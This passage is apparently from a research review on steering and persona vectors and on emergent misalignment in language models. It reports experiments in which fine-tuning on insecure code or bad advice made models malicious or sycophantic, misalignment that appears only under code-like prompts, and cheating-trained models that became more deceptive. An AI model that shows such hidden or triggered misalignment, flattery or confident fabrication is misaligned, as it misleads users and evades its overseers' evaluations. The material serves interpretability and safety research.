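We can do the same with the absolute-value network if we treat "returns large numbers" as the trait. We use the inputs 8 and 10 as examples of large outputs, and 0 and 2 as examples of small ones. The average of h1 is 9 for the first pair and 1 for the second, while h2 is zero for all four, so v is 8 for h1 and 0 for h2. Adding v at x = 3 raises the output from 3 to 11. Adding it at x = −3 also raises the output from 3 to 11, because h1 goes from 0 to 8 while h2 stays at 3.

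Chen and colleagues computed vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a vector strengthened its trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the vectors also predicted how a model's personality shifted after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples).

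In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), the original models had trait scores of 4% to 34%, and fine-tuning on examples of a trait raised those scores to between 89% and 100%. Subtracting the vectors from the original models brought the scores below 6%, usually without making the answers incoherent. But the experimenters didn't test this subtraction on the fine-tuned models, so the result doesn't show that it would undo the training.

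The recipe produces a vector for almost anything, because two averages nearly always differ, but that vector may be of little use. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that when different pairs of examples point in different directions, their average represents the behaviour poorly. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds no meaningful relation between how far apart the two averages are and how well steering works. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports failing to find a direction for giving in when a user pushes back.

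### Narrow training, broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked about things unrelated to code, which they called "emergent misalignment". Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests said that the insecure code was for a security course.

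Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, steered with the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

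The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made it answer in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them less misaligned. The increase in its activity also separated all the misaligned models examined from all the aligned ones.

Wang and colleagues suggest that during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. In their account, fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthens a malicious character because that makes the training answers more likely. The model then also shows that character's other behaviour.

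Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned, depending on the model and topic. Steering an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B with a single feature made 62% of its answers misaligned. Only a fifth of the features selected for their meaning caused misalignment when used for steering, though random features from the same pool almost never did. Features whose activity had risen more in fine-tuning were no more effective for steering.

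Other results from 2026 are less consistent. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code. Training a small add-on to the weights (LoRA) made 3.4% of answers misaligned, while training all the weights made 0.3% misaligned. Training all the weights on bad medical advice made about 22% misaligned. Nadaf found that in Qwen2.5-14B, the version framed as teaching material produced at least as much misalignment as the original insecure code.

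*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once. That is a reason to recheck a similar result from Wang and colleagues, who realigned GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning can erode a model's ability to tell characters apart. When fine-tuned models played a role, they gave more extreme ratings on questionnaires, and their answers varied more when they were asked the same question again in the same role. Both explanations could be partly right, since training could strengthen one character and blur the others.

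### Having a trait, acquiring it and showing it

Ylikoski's three questions about a glass also apply to a malicious model: how did it become malicious, what makes it malicious, and why did it give this malicious answer? An explanation of how it became malicious is etiological and cites its training. An explanation of what makes it malicious is constitutive, at least in Ylikoski's sense, and has to cite its weights. An explanation of a single answer is etiological if it cites what led to the answer, and constitutive if it describes the steps that made up the run.

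A direction can matter much more when a model learns a trait in fine-tuning than when it later shows that trait in its answers. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one, and used the differences in its activations to find a small group of directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. When Nadaf instead removed the directions only while the fine-tuned model was answering, misalignment fell by only 36%.

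So in this model, the directions seem necessary for acquiring the trait but account for only about a third of its expression afterwards. Both claims need qualifying. Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, and removing them when the model answers may just be a weaker intervention.

Steering a model along a direction during training can have the opposite effect from steering it while it answers. Chen and colleagues added a persona vector during fine-tuning to prevent a model from acquiring the trait. The idea is that if the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. Drake and Eberstadt did the reverse, subtracting the misalignment direction while a model trained on bad medical advice. This raised misalignment from about 24% to 50%, presumably because training compensated.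 However, adding a misalignment direction during training on secure or insecure code did not reliably create the trait, as it produced no more broad misalignment than random steering in their experiments.

The directions that steer traits may form long before the traits do. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, call a persona a "behavioral disposition". They looked for persona vectors at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. They could extract vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, and these vectors could still steer the finished assistant. A usable direction for evil therefore existed long before the model was trained as an assistant, but that doesn't mean the assistant has an evil disposition.

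Removing a direction from a model that already has a trait gives better evidence about what the trait depends on. When Drake and Eberstadt did this to a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers fell from about 21% to 10%. Removing a random direction left the rate near 22%.

| Result | What it helps to explain | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code makes GPT-4o broadly misaligned | Acquiring the trait | Etiological |
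| Removing directions throughout training prevents misalignment | Acquiring the trait | Etiological |
| Subtracting a feature changes one malicious answer | Showing the trait | Etiological |
| Removing a direction from a misaligned model halves its misaligned answers | Having the trait, for the kinds of question tested | Constitutive, but incomplete |
| Adding a direction makes an aligned model malicious | Why the *steered* model is malicious | Constitutive, but only for the steered model |

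### A lever need not be part of the basis

Adding the same vector on every input is like adding weights to the model. The steered model can therefore have a disposition that the original lacks, just as editing a fact can give a model's answers a common cause they didn't have before. Steering shows that adding the vector changes the trait, but not that the vector's direction normally produces the trait.

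In the absolute-value network, adding v raises the output whatever the input. But when the unaltered network returns 10 for −10, the whole output comes from h2. The vector leaves out h2 only because none of the examples used to compute it were negative. Someone who tested v on negative numbers would find that it raised the output as intended, and might wrongly conclude that h1 also produces the unaltered network's large outputs for those numbers.

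Some traits can be steered with more than one vector. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tried to reduce sycophancy with vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which other researchers had computed without sycophancy in mind. On average, these worked 68% as well as a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as well in Qwen 3 32B, though they were nearly at right angles to it. Random vectors also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, so part of the effect in that model may come from disturbing it in any direction. Kelkar and colleagues point out that different directions needn't mean different mechanisms, since later layers could turn them into the same thing.

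Steering can also work by changing a model's activations far more than the model normally does itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied tasks rather than character traits. They steered one model to put verbs into the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the typical difference between the model's activations when it was doing the task and when it wasn't. Vectors the size of that difference had almost no effect. Replacing the activation at the steered layer alone with the model's own activation from a successful run was also ineffective.

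Steering tends to add least to the traits a model already shows. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in two open models. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Steering raised scores most for traits like exaggeration and sycophancy, which the models didn't show strongly by default.

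This is partly because a trait that already scores 95 out of 100 can gain at most 5 points. Subtracting the vectors for natural traits would better test whether those vectors help produce the traits. But the pattern does mean that a large steering effect is often evidence about what a model could be made to do, rather than about its existing character.

The features that best induce a trait are not always good at removing it. When Vetter and colleagues subtracted features from misaligned models, one feature in Gemma 2 9B brought misalignment close to 1%. But the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it across models fine-tuned on different topics. Vetter and colleagues suggest that removal works best when the feature matches whatever is driving the misalignment in that model. Drake and Eberstadt similarly found that removing a direction identified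 in a model trained on insecure code did not reduce misalignment in the model trained on bad medical advice.

### From a direction to a basis

The basis of a trait could include the weights that produce activations along a particular direction in response to the right kind of prompt, and the later weights that respond to those activations. Strictly speaking, the direction itself can't belong to the basis, because a stored model has no activations. "The direction is part of the basis" is shorthand for a claim about both sets of weights.

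Nadaf's weight edits show that a direction can steer a trait even when editing the weights along that direction does not remove the trait. Only 0.3% of the fine-tuning change lay along the persona directions, and subtracting that part did not make the models less misaligned. In another experiment, Nadaf edited weights that write to the activations so that they no longer wrote along the directions. Injecting the directions still produced misalignment at the same strength as before, and extracting them again from the edited model gave nearly the same directions. The fine-tuning changes were far more concentrated in another set of weight directions than chance would predict, but Nadaf did not try editing those after training.

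*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) starts from the weights instead. For each model, the researchers collected 512 examples of it giving in to a user, estimated which weights contributed most to those answers, and set those weights to zero. They then tested for sycophancy under conditions they had not used to choose the weights. This is close to what is needed to explain the basis of sycophancy. But they conclude that the same weights also support "in-context updating", the ordinary ability to revise an answer given new information. The weights may therefore be part of the basis of sycophancy without being specific to it, and removing them could make a model less sycophantic but also worse at learning from what people tell it.

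Izawa and colleagues have made the most progress in finding which parts of a model produce a persona direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction changes sharply at the attention heads of layer 20 and stays much the same after that. Three of these heads contribute most of the direction, and steering only those three strengthened the traits with less damage to the text's coherence. They also found three such heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

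The same three heads did this for all six personas that Izawa and colleagues tested, including evil, humorous and passionate. Budding's condition is that a common factor for one type of case should not be involved in others, so the heads are not a common factor for evil in particular. They may be part of a general mechanism for style, and what makes an answer evil would then depend on what they write in that case. Izawa and colleagues found the heads by instructing the model to adopt a persona, and a model that became malicious through fine-tuning might use different heads.

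Much less is known about which parts of the model use these directions. Wang and colleagues say that their understanding of how features relate to behaviour is limited, and that studying circuits may be necessary. *Where is the Mind?* proposes that persona vectors are "gateway features", which open up paths that already exist in later parts of the model. If so, steering should fail once the model has settled on a path, whereas a vector that simply pushed the output towards certain words would still work at that point.

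Shih and colleagues give an example of good evidence that a model reads information it has stored. They trained a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then changed its internal record of the state partway through. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the changed state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for similar changes elsewhere. When they also changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. A later calculation evidently used the record to determine the state.

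The equivalent test for a trait would be to change a direction by an amount that occurs naturally and correctly predict how the effects will differ between situations. For example, a direction for sycophancy should make a model agree with a false claim when the user endorses it, but should not change the model's response to the same claim when nobody has endorsed it. Researchers would also need to check whether the direction is active whenever the unsteered model is sycophantic. This check is the top-down experiment that mutual manipulability requires in addition to bottom-up experiments such as steering and removal.

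It is unclear whether sycophancy would pass. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that different kinds of social pressure, such as flattery and group pressure, lead to sycophancy through different internal pathways. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not tested whether the same components respond to an opinion stated in different ways, or whether stated opinions and bare pushback ("Are you sure?") use the same mechanism. If the mechanisms differ, "sycophancy" may cover several dispositions, as "verb agreement" may in GPT-2 small.

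### Traits that don't show

A model can have a trait that never appears in the answers researchers sample. This can happen by chance. If a model gives a malicious answer to some question 3% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that 100 answers to that question will include no malicious ones. The researchers' questions may also fail to trigger the trait, or may contain something that masks it, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking.

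Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 22.3% when they asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples. When they instead fine-tuned on insecure code first and then on 10,000 good answers, there was almost no misalignment on the standard questions, and 0.41% with the formatting instruction.

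The model may have a broad disposition to malice that the good examples taught it to hold back except when a prompt looks like code, or it may have only a narrow disposition to be malicious when a prompt looks like code. Its answers fit both descriptions. Either is better than saying that the good examples removed the trait, as someone who saw only the standard results probably would.

Measuring the model's internal activity could help to show whether it has a broad disposition that it holds back or only a narrow one. If the disposition is broad, the activity that leads to malicious answers should also be present on ordinary questions, with something later blocking it, whereas if it is narrow, that activity should appear only with the formatting instruction. Dubiński and colleagues measured answers, not activations, but Wang and colleagues found suggestive evidence in a similar experiment.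 When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active on the test questions, although none of the answers counted as misaligned. This could be a sign of masking, or the activity may have been too weak to affect the answers.

A more active feature is not enough to identify the trait, either. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating in coding tasks. The resulting model had a misalignment score of 0%, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive. For example, it more often gave confident answers to questions that it could not answer without tools it didn't have. The feature's activity had correctly indicated a problem that the misalignment score missed. But adding the feature to the original GPT-4o did not increase this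 kind of deception, so the feature was probably a sign of it and not its cause.
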